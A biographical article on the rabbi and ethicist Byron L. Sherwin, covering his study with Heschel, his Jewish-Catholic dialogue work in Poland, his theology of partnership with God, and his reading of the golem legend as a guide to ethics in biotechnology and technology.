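# Byron L. Sherwin: Jewish theologian and ethicist at Spertus Institute

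## Education, study with Heschel and career at Spertus Institute

Byron Lee Sherwin (18 February 1946 – 22 May 2015) was an American rabbi, theologian and ethicist who taught for more than forty years at what is now Spertus Institute for Jewish Learning and Leadership, in Chicago. He belonged to Conservative Judaism, which treats Jewish law as binding but accepts its historical development. He wrote on Jewish theology, ethics and mysticism, and for a time he was the best-known Jewish participant in dialogue with the Catholic Church in Poland. Readers interested in technology mostly know him for his writings on the golem, an artificial being in Jewish legend that is usually made of clay, cannot speak, and is brought to life by combining Hebrew letters. Sherwin used the legend to think about biotechnology, intelligent machines and business corporations.

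Sherwin grew up in the Bronx, in a neighbourhood of Jews and Catholics. In Scott's *At Auschwitz, Looking For ‘A Lost Atlantis’*, a 1993 profile in the Catholic weekly Our Sunday Visitor, he recalled that "the Italians spoke Yiddish and Jews spoke Italian" there. He graduated from Columbia University and earned his doctorate from the University of Chicago's Committee on the History of Culture. The Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, which trains Conservative rabbis, ordained him. JUF's *Rabbi Byron Sherwin, Jewish scholar and ethicist at Spertus, dies*, the fullest of the obituaries, lists these three institutions. DePaul University (2000), announcing a lecture he was to give there, also listed New York University.

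No reliable source gives the year of Sherwin's ordination or doctorate. He was studying at the Seminary by early 1968 and joined the Spertus faculty in 1970. He may have finished the doctorate while already teaching, but this is a guess based on Spertus and the University of Chicago being in the same city.

### Heschel's student

Sherwin's most important teacher at the Seminary was Abraham Joshua Heschel (1907–1972), who taught there from the mid-1940s until his death. Heschel came from Warsaw and belonged to a family of rabbis in Hasidism, a movement of mystical piety that began in eighteenth-century Eastern Europe. *The Human and the Holy* (Moore, 1989) stresses that he wrote for Christian as well as Jewish readers. In 1965 he marched with Martin Luther King Jr. at Selma, and later said, "I felt my legs were praying" (quoted in *Commonweal*). That same year he helped found a clergy movement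 against the Vietnam War. His contacts with Rome during the Second Vatican Council helped win Jewish support for the Council's 1965 declaration on the Jews.

Decades later, in a review for Tikkun titled *Abraham Joshua Heschel*, a fellow student recalled an evening seminar that Sherwin attended in Heschel's office in early 1968. Daniel Berrigan, a Catholic priest and anti-war activist, turned up in the corridor, and Heschel brought him in to make his case that Heschel should join him in breaking the law and going to jail. Berrigan cited the prophet Jeremiah, whose opponents threw him into a pit for protesting against the war with Babylon. He argued that Americans who went on enjoying their freedom shared the guilt for the killing in Vietnam, and that only a break with the government could clear them.

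Heschel asked each student in the room what he should do. He then asked Berrigan how many Vietnamese lives the act would save. Berrigan would not answer, because he believed the task was now to save souls. Heschel replied, with some irritation, that Vietnamese lives came first, and he kept to legal protest.

The clearest account of what Sherwin took from these years is *Rabin dr Byron L. Sherwin*, a memoir by his friend Waldemar Chrostowski (2017), a Polish priest and biblical scholar. Chrostowski describes Heschel's influence on Sherwin as enormous. He cites Heschel's complaint, which Sherwin repeated in an essay published in Polish, that American Judaism had become deeply anti-theological and that Jews had forgotten that Judaism is a way of thinking as well as a way of acting. Some people disliked this criticism, but Sherwin agreed with it, which helps to explain why he kept returning to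 theology although he was best known as an ethicist.

Sherwin also thought that Heschel had never received the recognition he deserved. Soon after arriving at Spertus, he arranged for the college to give Heschel an honorary doctorate. Heschel died not long afterwards, in December 1972. According to Chrostowski, Sherwin asked in a later interview what if they hadn't done it.

Sherwin wrote about Heschel for the rest of his career. His *Abraham Joshua Heschel* (1979) is a 53-page booklet in the series Makers of Contemporary Theology. The journal *Conservative Judaism* published his article "A Minyan of Years-and Tears". The Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, lists it in the same issue as a piece on Heschel ten years after his death. A minyan is the quorum of ten required for Jewish public prayer, so the title presumably refers to those ten years. The journal devoted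 another issue to Heschel, and Sherwin contributed "Memories and Meanings of Being Heschel's Disciple". AbeBooks lists it with essays by Heschel's daughter Susannah and the anti-war chaplain William Sloane Coffin.

The largest of these projects was a book he edited with Harold Kasimow, a professor of religious studies at Grinnell College in Iowa and another former student of Heschel's. In *Dr. Harold Kasimow*, Kasimow recalls travelling from Philadelphia to New York once a week in 1971 for a seminar that Heschel gave to rabbinical students, then going to Heschel's office for sources for his dissertation. Sherwin and Kasimow took their book's title from "No Religion Is an Island", Heschel's inaugural lecture at Union Theological Seminary, a Protestant school in New York. Heschel (1966) argued in the lecture that religions, like nations, cannot live in isolation from one another.

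*No Religion Is an Island* (1991), edited by Kasimow and Sherwin, reprints Heschel's lecture, followed by thirteen essays by people who had known him, studied under him or argued with him. Sherwin wrote one essay and Berrigan, who had visited in 1968, wrote another. The other contributors include Muslim and South Asian scholars as well as Jews and Christians. Cardinal Johannes Willebrands and the novelist Jerzy Kosinski wrote the two forewords. A Polish translation followed in 2005, according to Kasimow's list of his publications. By then Sherwin had been presenting Heschel's argument in Poland for about fifteen years.

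### Spertus

Spertus Institute is a small private college of Jewish studies. It opened in 1924 as the College of Jewish Studies. In 1970, the year Sherwin arrived, it took the name of two donors, the brothers Maurice and Herman Spertus. It became Spertus Institute of Jewish Studies in 1993 and adopted its present name in 2013. It grants graduate degrees, and many of its students work, or are preparing to work, for Jewish schools, charities and community organisations.

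Sherwin spent his whole teaching career at Spertus. According to JUF, he was dean and vice president from 1984 to 2001, which matches Chrostowski's count of seventeen years as vice president in charge of academic affairs. He was also Distinguished Service Professor and directed the doctoral programs. His subjects were Jewish philosophy, mysticism and ethics. When he started, few American colleges taught Judaism. His works listed in the library catalogue VIAF include a study of higher Jewish education in the United States that uses Spertus as its case.

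Hal Lewis, who was president of Spertus when Sherwin died, had once been his student. In a tribute printed by JUF, Lewis said that Sherwin made students "traverse the bridge between theory and practice" and expected them to bring "scholarly sensibilities to their communal work, and realpolitik to their scholarship". Lewis valued learning how to think through a Jewish problem more than any particular lecture. The emphasis on practice suited a school whose students often had day jobs in Jewish organisations, and it resembles Heschel's question to Berrigan about how many lives a gesture would save. Chrostowski writes that Sherwin counted his students' achievements as his greatest successes.

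Two honorary degrees came in 1996, a Doctor of Hebrew Letters from the Jewish Theological Seminary and a Doctor of Humane Letters from Spertus.

### Poland and the Catholic Church

Sherwin's work with Catholics began in earnest in Chicago in 1989, when he ran a seminar at Spertus for 22 Polish priests who taught in universities and seminaries. The seminar gave him his first close contact with Poles and took place during a bitter quarrel between Jews and Catholics over moving a convent near Auschwitz. Sherwin also directed Spertus's centre for the study of Eastern European Jewry, named after Joseph Bernardin, the city's cardinal. Scott dates the centre to 1987, while Chrostowski writes that it was newly founded when Sherwin took charge of it after the seminar.

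The centre deliberately chose priests who trained other priests, to reach the next generation of Polish clergy. In 1990 the Polish bishops issued a pastoral letter condemning antisemitism, to be read in every parish in the country. Scott suggests that the letter was "perhaps" an early result of the centre's efforts. The timing fits and the centre worked with the bishops concerned, but Scott gives no evidence that the centre shaped the text.

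Sherwin first went to Poland in May 1990. He visited Warsaw, Lublin, Kraków, Auschwitz and the Catholic shrine at Częstochowa, met the primate, Cardinal Józef Glemp, and sat in on a meeting of the bishops' commission for dialogue with Judaism. Chrostowski organised more trips for him over the next few years and often interpreted. In an old Kraków cemetery, Sherwin found one of his distant ancestors buried beside one of Heschel's, and he took this as something close to a sign. He told Scott that directing the Polish work was the "fulfillment of my destiny, if not my training".

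Sherwin certainly lectured widely in Polish seminaries, but it is less clear which of his lectures were firsts. Scott calls him the first rabbi in 400 years to lecture at the Catholic seminary in Białystok, and the first Jew ever to lecture on Judaism at the University of Warsaw. DePaul University called him the first rabbi to teach at Christian seminaries in Poland, which seems to conflict with Scott's implication that a rabbi had lectured at Białystok four centuries earlier. Neither source supports its claims with evidence. Chrostowski, who translated for Sherwin in many of these seminaries and had every reason to mention a record, mentions none, so the claims are best attributed to Scott and DePaul.

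Sherwin preferred Jewish-Christian dialogue in Poland to dialogue in America. He told Scott that Jews and Christians in America mostly met over social causes, while in Poland he found an interest in theology. At a conference of Catholic and Jewish scholars in Poland in May 1992, he proposed a new Jewish view of Jesus. Jews who had suffered at Christian hands had long called Jesus a "false messiah", meaning a fraud and a betrayer of his people. Sherwin offered the term "failed messiah" instead. He argued that Jewish tradition has a place for such figures, critics of their society who suffered and died trying to turn Jews from their ways before the Messiah comes. In his view, Jesus could not have been the Messiah whom Jews expect, because poverty, injustice and war persist. But Jews could accept him as "a Jewish messiah, but not the Messiah", and read him as a Jew with something to say to other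 Jews.

This requires something of both sides, since it withdraws an old insult but still flatly denies the central Christian claim about Jesus. Sherwin seems to have intended that. He liked to quote a saying of Mendel of Kotzk, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master: if I am I only because you are you, then neither of us is himself, but if each of us is himself on his own account, we can talk.

His other theme in Poland was what Polish Jewry had achieved before the Germans destroyed it. He thought many American Jews saw Poland only as a graveyard and the capital of antisemitism. This cut them off from the country where Hasidism had flourished and where, in his view, the greatest Jewish spiritual teachers since the Bible had lived. He called it "the lost Atlantis of East European Jewish life". Poles had lost something as well, because the history of Poland is incomplete without its Jews. He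 acknowledged the long periods of discrimination, but he also described centuries in which Jewish life prospered and the two communities lived in peace.

A Polish collection on this subject, *Duchowe dziedzictwo Żydów polskich* ("The Spiritual Heritage of Polish Jews"), was published in 1995 in 10,000 copies and sold out quickly. Its English counterpart is *Sparks Amidst the Ashes: The Spiritual Legacy of Polish Jewry*. The "sparks" in the title recall a Hasidic belief, which Sherwin applied to himself, that every soul carries holy sparks matching those of a particular place and that a person has to travel there to join them. Sherwin then edited *John Paul II and Interreligious Dialogue* (1999) with Kasimow, on the Polish pope's dealings with other religions. It appeared in Polish two years later.

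Chrostowski reports that some reviews of the 1995 book were unfriendly, and sums up one of them in the question "Why expose yourself like that?" He attributes the hostility to people who wanted the Church to talk to Jews "on its knees", making one concession after another. Chrostowski took part in this quarrel, and his account gives only one side of it. In 1998 he resigned as co-chairman of the Polish Council of Christians and Jews, and he and Sherwin had less contact during the crisis around his resignation. He also says Sherwin feared that political correctness would undo a dialogue they had struggled to begin.

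The Council had honoured Sherwin in 1992 with its title "Man of Reconciliation", given to people from outside Poland who bring Christians and Jews closer together. DePaul University calls him the first recipient, but Polska Rada Chrześcijan i Żydów's *Alex Dancyg uhonorowany przez Polską Radę Chrześcijan i Żydów tytułem Człowiek Pojednania*, the Council's announcement of a later award, lists him second, after Stephan Schreiner of Germany. It is therefore safer to call him one of the first.

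Accounts of his state decoration also differ. *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (1995), published in the official gazette Monitor Polski, records that President Lech Wałęsa awarded him the Officer's Cross of the Order of Merit of the Republic of Poland on 18 September 1995 for improving Polish-Jewish relations. Chrostowski mistakenly remembers it as the Knight's Cross of the Order of Polonia Restituta. The same decree gave the Officer's Cross to Father John Pawlikowski, an American Catholic who also later received the Council's title.

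Sherwin's interfaith work eventually extended beyond Catholics. According to Greg Kofford Books' *Byron L. Sherwin*, he wrote a chapter for a volume on what Latter-day Saints can learn from Jewish religious experience.

Counts of his books vary by source and date. Scott credited him with a dozen in 1993, and DePaul University with more than 20 in 2000. For his whole career, JUF gives "more than 28", and Chrostowski gives 31 plus a translated Haggadah. *Byron Sherwin*, an author's note from the JCPA, an Israeli research centre, gives thirty. Some of these figures include volumes he edited, which probably explains part of the difference.

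## Books on Jewish theology and ethics

Sherwin set out most of his theology and ethics in four books published between 1990 and 2009. They share an idea he called partnership with God, which holds that God left creation unfinished and gave human beings the task of improving it.

### Linking thought and practice

Sherwin (1990) argued in *In Partnership with God*, the earliest of the four books, that Jewish tradition had always connected thought with action and that modern Jewish scholarship had cut the connection. He complained that his fellow scholars specialised in tiny fields, or kept to texts from one country and one period, without surveying the classical literature as a whole. Sherwin wanted to use all of it on the problems of his own day. He set out a programme for scholarship, discussed the philosophy of Jewish law, and then took up practical subjects, including healing, euthanasia,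 giving, repentance, and relations between parents and children.

Sherwin's writing on euthanasia is a good example of how he worked. In *Jewish Views on Euthanasia*, a chapter in a collection on assisted suicide, he traced Jewish opinion back to a passage on martyrdom in the Talmud, the central collection of early rabbinic law, debate and story. The passage is almost certainly the death of Rabbi Hanina ben Teradion. The Romans wrapped him in a Torah scroll and burned him, with wet wool over his heart to slow his death. He refused to open his mouth to let the flames in, but he agreed when the executioner offered to remove the wool. Deciding whether to remove the wool is much like deciding whether to switch off a ventilator. Sherwin followed the discussion through later literature and distinguished active from passive euthanasia, and extending life from prolonging death.

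In *Toward a Jewish theology*, Sherwin (1991) turned from practice to belief. He proposed a method for "doing" Jewish theology and applied it to love and law, the awe of God, evil, the Holocaust, the human body, ethics and the end of days. His sources ranged from the Hebrew Bible through medieval mysticism to modern political theology, and he treated theology as an art that depends on scholarship. The publisher lists the book as Sherwin (1992).

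A historian could object that this way of reading conflates authors who lived a thousand years apart and had different things in mind. Sherwin answers this in the last of the four books, *Faith Finding Meaning*. According to a review in the journal Shofar, he used "Torah" for the entire body of Jewish teaching, with biblical and rabbinic interpretation at its core and contemporary scholars at its edge, and regarded it as a single organic unit. That is a religious claim, and readers who do not share it have less reason to accept arguments that combine texts from such different periods.

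### A world "created to be made"

The partnership idea is an argument of this kind. It begins with the odd grammar of Genesis 2:3, where the Hebrew literally says that on the seventh day God rested from the work that he "created to make". The last verb seems redundant, since the creating is already over. Sherwin took the phrase to mean that the world was "created to be made". On his reading, God produced the raw materials out of nothing and stopped before the work was complete.

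The next step comes from Judah Loew, the sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague and the subject of a book Sherwin published in 1982. In *Golems in the Biotech Century*, Sherwin (2007) quotes Loew as writing that everything God created "needs completion (hashlamah) and repair (tikkun)", and concludes that human beings have a divine mandate to complete and repair it. Loew also wrote about things that people make and nature does not. Because people make them through natural processes, he wrote, it is as if they had entered the world to be created. On this view, a new invention extends nature rather than violating it.

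Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, traces the word "partner" to a statement in the Talmud that a judge who gives a completely true verdict becomes, as it were, God's partner in creation. In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (Rubin, 2013), he objects that this passage praises good judgment, not the making of things. Sherwin also used a parable about a king who leaves his servants piles of flour, flax and grapes. The king rewards the servant who turns them into useful goods and punishes the one who only guards them.

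Sherwin connected this with the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own image. Rubin reports that Sherwin thought people bear that image to the extent that they have and use "moral and creative volition". Someone who improves the world therefore imitates God. Sherwin applied the charge of "playing God" only to people who think they can create out of nothing, believe they are all-powerful, forget where their creative power comes from, or let it make them arrogant.

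None of these texts proves Sherwin's conclusion alone. The Genesis verse can be read in other ways, and Rubin says the parable's origin is uncertain. Rubin also criticises much of what Sherwin did with his view, but finds similar ideas in Jonathan Sacks, a former chief rabbi in Britain, and in the Lubavitcher Rebbe, the leader of a large Hasidic movement.

Sherwin also used the idea of partnership with God to respond to the problem of evil. He held that evil is part of the world before the Messiah comes, and that a person can act against it, in the world and in himself, as what the Shofar reviewer calls a "co-creator with God". This view gives people a way to respond to evil but doesn't explain why God would make a world that needed so much repair.

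### The rabbis' calf

Sherwin also used these texts to defend genetically modified food, which did not exist when they were written. He started from a Talmudic story about two rabbis, Hanina and Oshaia, who were too poor to buy food for the Sabbath and created a calf by magic. Medieval commentators explained that they did it by combining Hebrew letters. Jewish law does not prohibit what they did, so Sherwin counted it as permitted magic or technology.

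He then cited Menahem ha-Meiri, a fourteenth-century Talmud commentator. Commenting on the magical creation of life, Meiri wrote that anyone who knew how to make creatures without natural procreation could do so, because "anything natural is permitted". Sherwin inferred that genetic engineering and cloning are not unnatural merely because they use asexual methods. The rabbis' motive also mattered to him. They made the calf because they were hungry, and modified crops could feed hungry people and supply vitamins their diets lack.

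With this in place, Sherwin answered three claims that he found among opponents of modified food, of whom he named Prince Charles:

- *Genetic engineers usurp God's role.* Sherwin replied that a world "created to be made" is one that people have a mandate to edit.
- *Genetic engineering inevitably leads to disaster.* He replied that neither history nor experience supports this.
- *The natural is always better than the artificial.* He replied that a modified soybean is still a soybean, and that typhoons and cancer are natural as well.

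Sherwin ruled out using bioengineering for weapons of mass destruction, but thought using it to preserve health was allowed and perhaps even required.

The classical texts remove only one objection, that making new forms of life is wrong in itself. The rest of Sherwin's case depends on facts about benefit and risk. He saw no hard evidence that modified foods endanger health, and he wrote that Zambia's government let its citizens die in 2002 by refusing American food aid during a famine. He gave no figures for such deaths. A reader could accept everything he says about the calf and still disagree with him about Zambia.

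### The ethics of Judaism and the ethics of Jews

In the third book, *Jewish ethics for the twenty-first century: Living in the image of God*, Sherwin (2000) returned to practical questions and tried to explain what makes an ethical position Jewish. Louis Jacobs, a British rabbi and theologian, wrote the foreword. Some lists date the book to 1999.

Sherwin distinguished the ethics of Judaism from the ethics of Jews and argued that the two often conflict. If he is right, a poll of Jews would not show what Judaism teaches about cloning, for example. Finding that out would require studying the texts, as Sherwin did with the calf.

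He also called the "Judeo-Christian ethic" an obsolete myth, arguing that Jewish and Christian ethics start from radically different theological assumptions and apply them by different methods. This view fits the approach he had taken during a decade of building ties with Polish Catholics. He had always wanted each side to speak from its own tradition, and a shared ethic that blurs their differences would leave them less to talk about.

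### Semantic displacement

In the 1990 book, Sherwin blamed scholars for separating Jewish thought from Jewish life. By 2009 his complaint had broadened to American Jews in general. The opening chapter of Sherwin (2009), *Faith finding meaning*, is titled "From Crypto-Jews to Crypto-Judaism". Crypto-Jews practised Judaism in secret while professing another religion. The title seems to reverse this, describing people who are openly Jewish but whose Judaism is hard to find.

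In *Faith Finding Meaning*, Sherwin started from Heschel's warning of a "second Holocaust", a spiritual destruction of Judaism that American Jews were bringing on themselves through assimilation. Sherwin argued that they had replaced their religion with "substitute faiths". The Shofar reviewer describes these as secular foundations for Jewish identity that arose in the last few centuries, and reports that Sherwin used sociological and demographic studies to show that they had failed to sustain Judaism as a faith. Wallace Greene, who reviewed the paperback for the Jewish Book Council (2013), gives the examples of community centres, federations and social action groups, which together form a kind of civil religion. Many of Sherwin's students worked in organisations of this kind.

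Sherwin saw changes in the use of Jewish vocabulary as one symptom of the problem. He wrote that most Jews today are "culturally, conceptually, and semantically displaced" from Judaism's basic texts and ideas. Semantic displacement, as he called it, happens when people keep using an old word but give it a meaning foreign to the tradition it came from. Because the word still sounds Jewish, speakers may not notice that they are using it to mean something else.

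Late in life, Sherwin made this case about *tikkun olam* ("repair of the world") in an essay for the JCPA. Many American Jews use the phrase for almost any social action, but in early rabbinic law it was a reason for particular legal measures that kept society in order. The example is awkward for Sherwin because Loew also used *tikkun* for the repair that creation needs, and Sherwin had applied Loew's statement to genetic engineering.

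According to Greene, Sherwin believed that theological creativity comes from drawing new meanings out of old texts, so he needed a way to tell a legitimate new meaning from a displaced one. Rubin suggests that Sherwin's own use of the golem may be a case of semantic displacement.

According to the Shofar reviewer, Sherwin held that a valid Jewish theology must be authentic, coherent, contemporary and accepted by the community. Greene gives the last criterion as "communicable", which is a much weaker requirement. If most Jews have lost touch with the texts, their acceptance of a theology is weak evidence that it is sound. Requiring acceptance makes more sense if the community consists of Jews who already practise. Greene's review gives some support to this reading, since he takes Sherwin to mean that only someone committed to Jewish observance can fully understand Jewish theology.

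The book's title adapts "faith seeking understanding", a phrase from the medieval Christian thinker Anselm of Canterbury. Sherwin wanted theology to begin with a person's search for meaning rather than with abstract concepts such as the nature of God. He compared the covenant between God and Israel to a relationship of love, and he described four places where a person can meet God: the self, the world, the sacred word and the sacred deed.

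Deeds mattered to Sherwin because he regarded halakhah, Jewish religious law, as the "practical theology" of Judaism, through which people act on their beliefs. In 1990 he had accused scholars of breaking this link between thought and action. He also thought that keeping the law means little to someone who never considers the beliefs behind it, such as resurrection or the authority of rabbinic interpretation.

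Both reviewers liked the book. The Shofar reviewer calls it "scholarly and lucid" and finds its response to the question of faith very creative. Greene recommends it to rabbinical students and experienced rabbis, and praises the clear writing and the notes, but he remarks that the theology itself starts only in the second half. He also reports that Sherwin condemned some liberal forms of Jewish thought as idolatrous, and reminds readers that Sherwin was a Conservative rabbi.

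The population studies Sherwin used could show that secular substitutes had failed to keep Jews in the faith, but not that the return to theology he wanted would succeed.

### Life as a work of art

Sherwin also applied the idea of unfinished creation to individuals, whom God left to work on their own character. In *Creating an Ethical Jewish Life*, their anthology of classical Jewish ethical writing, Sherwin and Rabbi Seymour Cohen wrote, "It is the human task to complete God's unfinished artistic masterpiece—the human person."

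Sherwin developed this idea for general readers in *Crafting the Soul: Creating Your Life as a Work of Art* (1998), where he calls the process "soulcrafting". He reviews what earlier thinkers said about the meaning of life, argues that much of modern culture hinders a spiritual life, and suggests how to build one anyway.

The subtitle closely resembles Heschel's advice to young people, in a television interview recorded shortly before his death, to "build life as if it were a work of art". Sherwin, as his student, may well have known the interview. But the comparison of life to art is much older than either of them, so the similar wording does not establish that Sherwin took it from Heschel.

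## From Judah Loew to the golem legend

Sherwin came to the golem through Judah Loew, the rabbi who, according to legend, made the most famous one. In *Mystical theology and social dissent*, Sherwin (1982) studied the life and works of Loew, who died in 1609. The first chapter covers Loew in legend, and the third turns to "the man behind the legends". Most of the later chapters explain Loew's views on God, the Torah, Jews and Gentiles, human perfection and the Messiah, and one connects his mystical theology with social reform.

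The golem was a side issue in this book. The publisher's description of the 2006 paperback, *Mystical Theology and Social Dissent*, places Loew's "true importance" in his theology and his call to reform Jewish communal life. The historical Loew had no connection with a golem. According to David Katz's review in the London Review of Books, *The day the golem went berserk*, people earlier told the story about Elijah of Chelm, another sixteenth-century rabbi, and transferred it to Loew only in the second half of the eighteenth century, to explain an unusual custom in the Prague congregation's prayers.

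Sherwin soon wrote a separate work on the legend, a 55-page booklet called *The Golem Legend: Origins and Implications* (1985). Its last page is a list of films. "Moral Implications of the Golem Legend" followed in 1990 as a chapter of *In Partnership with God*. His full-length book on the subject, *Golems Among Us: How a Jewish Legend Can Help Us Navigate the Biotech Century*, came out in 2004.

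Sherwin then condensed the book's argument into a lecture, which he gave at Waterloo University in Ontario on 29 March 2005 and at the Lutheran School of Theology at Chicago on 11 April. *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published a version in March 2007 as "Golems in the Biotech Century". Sherwin also continued to discuss Loew, and in December 2009 he gave a lecture at Spertus for the 400th anniversary of Loew's death. WBEZ's recording of it is titled *Golems, Theology, and Social Reform* (2009).

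In the 2007 article, Sherwin gives reasons for reading the legend today but doesn't say how he came to it. The order of his works suggests that research on Loew led him to the legend and that he later found a use for it in discussing biotechnology. In *Creating Golems* (2017), Erik Thorstensen, a researcher in Oslo, quotes a passage from Sherwin's 2004 book that fits this account. Sherwin wrote that the sequencing of the human genome had given medieval ideas about the power of letters "a new meaning and relevance". That explains why the legend mattered to him in 2004, but by then he had been writing about it for over twenty years.

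Sherwin was not the first to connect golems with technology, and he cites three precedents. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, called the machine "the modern counterpart of the golem". In 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, named a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute "Golem One". In 1982, the year Sherwin's book on Loew appeared, a US presidential commission compared gene splicing to the creation of a golem in its report *Splicing Life*.

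Wiener is a weaker precedent than his title suggests. Rubin points out that the Jewish golem has a tiny part in the book, and that Wiener preferred stories such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw" when he discussed the dangers of machines. Scholem compared the computer with the golem much more systematically, though partly in fun.

In *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas*, the Forward's reviewer of *Golems Among Us* praises as truly original Sherwin's idea that a new kind of being need not count as either a person or a thing. The reviewer also criticizes the book for padding, chapters that read like separate essays, and heavy reliance on newspaper and magazine articles for the science. The book also reached medical readers through Holstein and Knobel's (2004) review in The Lancet, *Metaphor, my precious?*

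### Rava's artificial man

The oldest golem story is a 23-word Aramaic passage in the Talmud that does not use the word "golem". Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man did not answer his questions, Zeira concluded that a colleague had made him and told him to return to his dust. The passage contains no explanation or condemnation of Rava's experiment or Zeira's decision to end it. The story of the two rabbis and their calf immediately follows.

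The word "golem" appears once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something like an unformed substance or an embryo. Early rabbis also described Adam as a golem whom God had shaped but not yet finished. Sherwin liked this tradition because it makes a golem the ancestor of every human being.

Sherwin's main conclusion from Rava's story was that Jewish law does not prohibit making an artificial man. Rubin puts more weight on the story's context. The larger discussion is about forbidden magic, and just before the story Rava claims that the righteous could create a world if they wanted to. Because the man Rava made could not speak, Rubin suggests that Rava either was less righteous than he needed to be or had overestimated what the righteous can do. An essay in Sapir (2023) also reads the story as a warning, but sees in the calf a clear recognition of technology's benefits.

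Rava's story alone is weak evidence that making a golem is permitted, since the lack of condemnation in the Talmud may mean very little. Menahem ha-Meiri explicitly permits it, which gives Sherwin stronger support.

### Three stages of the legend

Sherwin divided the legend's history into three stages. The first, found in rabbinic, mystical, magical and legal texts, runs from about the third century to the eighteenth. The golem of these texts is passive and obedient. It has a human form but no human soul, and it cannot reproduce. Its makers create it by combining letters, often including the four-letter name of God, and they often destroy it soon afterwards. Some texts describe making a golem as a profound experience of communion with God.

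Between the eighteenth century and the early twentieth, storytellers gave the golem work, such as household chores or protecting Jews from attack. It became enormously strong and could run amok, but its maker could always stop it. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* quotes an example from Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi and a descendant of Elijah of Chelm. In the story, Elijah saw his golem growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. He pulled the name of God from its forehead and it fell to dust, but it scarred his face in the process.

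In the Prague version, as Katz retells it, Loew put a parchment with God's name in the golem's mouth and took it out every Friday evening so the golem would rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgot. The golem went berserk and threatened the whole community until Loew tore the parchment out, and he never revived the golem.

The best-known version of the golem legend comes from a 1909 book by Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, in which Loew's golem defends the Jews of Prague against false charges of ritual murder. Rosenberg invented most of the book, though he claimed to have an old manuscript. Sherwin described the book as a deft mixture of classical texts and "literary fabrications".

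In the final stage of the legend that Sherwin described, from about the middle of the twentieth century, the golem is an evil monster that overpowers its maker. He attributed this version mostly to non-Jewish writers, artists and filmmakers, and gave the example of the Galactic Golem, an enemy of Superman.

The division is useful, but the dates are doubtful. Thorstensen mentions a letter of 1674 about a Polish rabbi's golem, and Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* traces the malfunctioning servant to the seventeenth century, so the more practical and dangerous golem seems older than Sherwin allowed. The evil golem also has earlier precedents. Rubin finds the plot of a golem that escapes control and causes havoc in Jacob Grimm's version of 1808, Paul Wegener's film of 1920 and H. Leivick's play of 1921. Leivick wrote in Yiddish, so outsiders were not the only ones to tell the story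 this way.

According to the Jewish Review of Books essay, the legend's modern popularity is mostly due to non-Jewish writers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This history makes it harder to distinguish an authentic Jewish golem, which its maker can control, from a later distortion. Sherwin needed that distinction for his comparison with Frankenstein.

### The golem and Frankenstein

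Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus", after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. Sherwin likewise read Victor Frankenstein as a man who takes a power that belongs to God, misuses it and causes disaster. He thought this story lay behind many objections to biotechnology, including those from the Catholic Church, Protestant evangelicals and secular critics such as Leon Kass, who chaired the US president's bioethics panel. He cited Willard Gaylin's 1972 magazine article on human cloning, "The Frankenstein Myth Is Real", as an influential early example.

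Some literary scholars think that the golem legend influenced Shelley, and Katz's review calls the golem the "ancestor" of her monster. Sherwin found no definitive evidence for this and thought that Frankenstein had instead influenced recent versions of the golem. Grimm published his golem story ten years before Shelley's novel, so she could conceivably have known of the legend. Thorstensen does report an influence in film, where Wegener's golem inspired the way Boris Karloff moved in the 1931 *Frankenstein*.

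According to the Jewish Review of Books, Shelley's monster is lonely, eloquent and painfully self-aware, while the golem is usually mute and dull.

Sherwin cared about the history because he wanted to use the golem legend to offer a different attitude to new technology. The publisher's description of his *Golems Among Us* presents the legend as an alternative both to the Frankenstein view and to the "ebullient enthusiasm" of people who expect a future without risk. In the golem stories Sherwin favoured, making life is not a sin and does not always lead to disaster, and the maker can undo his work.

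However, two stories with separate origins can carry the same warning. In a medieval tale that Rubin retells, a man named Jeremiah makes a golem that can speak, and it rebukes him for imitating God, warning that people will now say "there is no God in the world but you". Jeremiah accepts the rebuke and decides that people should study how to make a golem but should not make one. This is close to the lesson that Sherwin took from *Frankenstein*, and it comes from the older Jewish tradition, not from a modern film. Talking golems are very rare in that tradition, so the tale weakens his contrast without overturning it.

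### Five lessons

In the 2007 article, Sherwin drew five lessons from the legend:

1. *People may make new life.* Jewish law does not prohibit what Rava and the makers of the calf did.
2. *People should complete creation.* This is the idea of partnership with God.
3. *Technical skill needs wisdom.* A maker has to ask whether doing something is wise as well as whether it is possible.
4. *Risk is not certain disaster.* Creative work can go wrong, but catastrophe is not inevitable.
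5. *Do not make what you cannot control.* Golems cannot reproduce, and Sherwin took one reason to be that they would otherwise multiply out of control.

Sherwin supported the lesson about wisdom with a sum. Hebrew letters double as numerals, so every Hebrew word has a numerical value, and interpreters have long looked for meaning in words whose values match. The consonants of "golem" are gimel (3), lamed (30) and mem (40). The word for wisdom, *hokhmah*, consists of het (8), kaf (20), mem (40) and he (5):

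- golem: 3 + 30 + 40 = 73
- hokhmah: 8 + 20 + 40 + 5 = 73

He wrote that the match is "not coincidental" but acknowledged that it works in only one spelling. Many writers add the letter vav (6) to "golem", which makes 79. Readers who don't share the tradition can treat the sum as a memory aid, since the lesson makes sense without it.

Sherwin believed that part of wisdom is knowing when to stop, as God did on the seventh day. In *Golems Among Us* he listed signs that it is time to stop, such as when "the creatures we invent to serve us end up as our masters". Rubin agrees, but remarks that it would be better to stop well before things got that bad.

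The lesson about risk comes from an old rabbinic saying, unrelated to golems, about whether to give up a bee's honey because of its sting. In *Biomedical Issues*, a talk to an international conference of Christians and Jews in Chicago, Sherwin (2005) used the saying to defend stem cell research without mentioning the golem legend. The duty to complete creation rests on Genesis and on Loew's writings, and Loew never claimed to have made a golem. So at least two of the five lessons do not depend on the legend.

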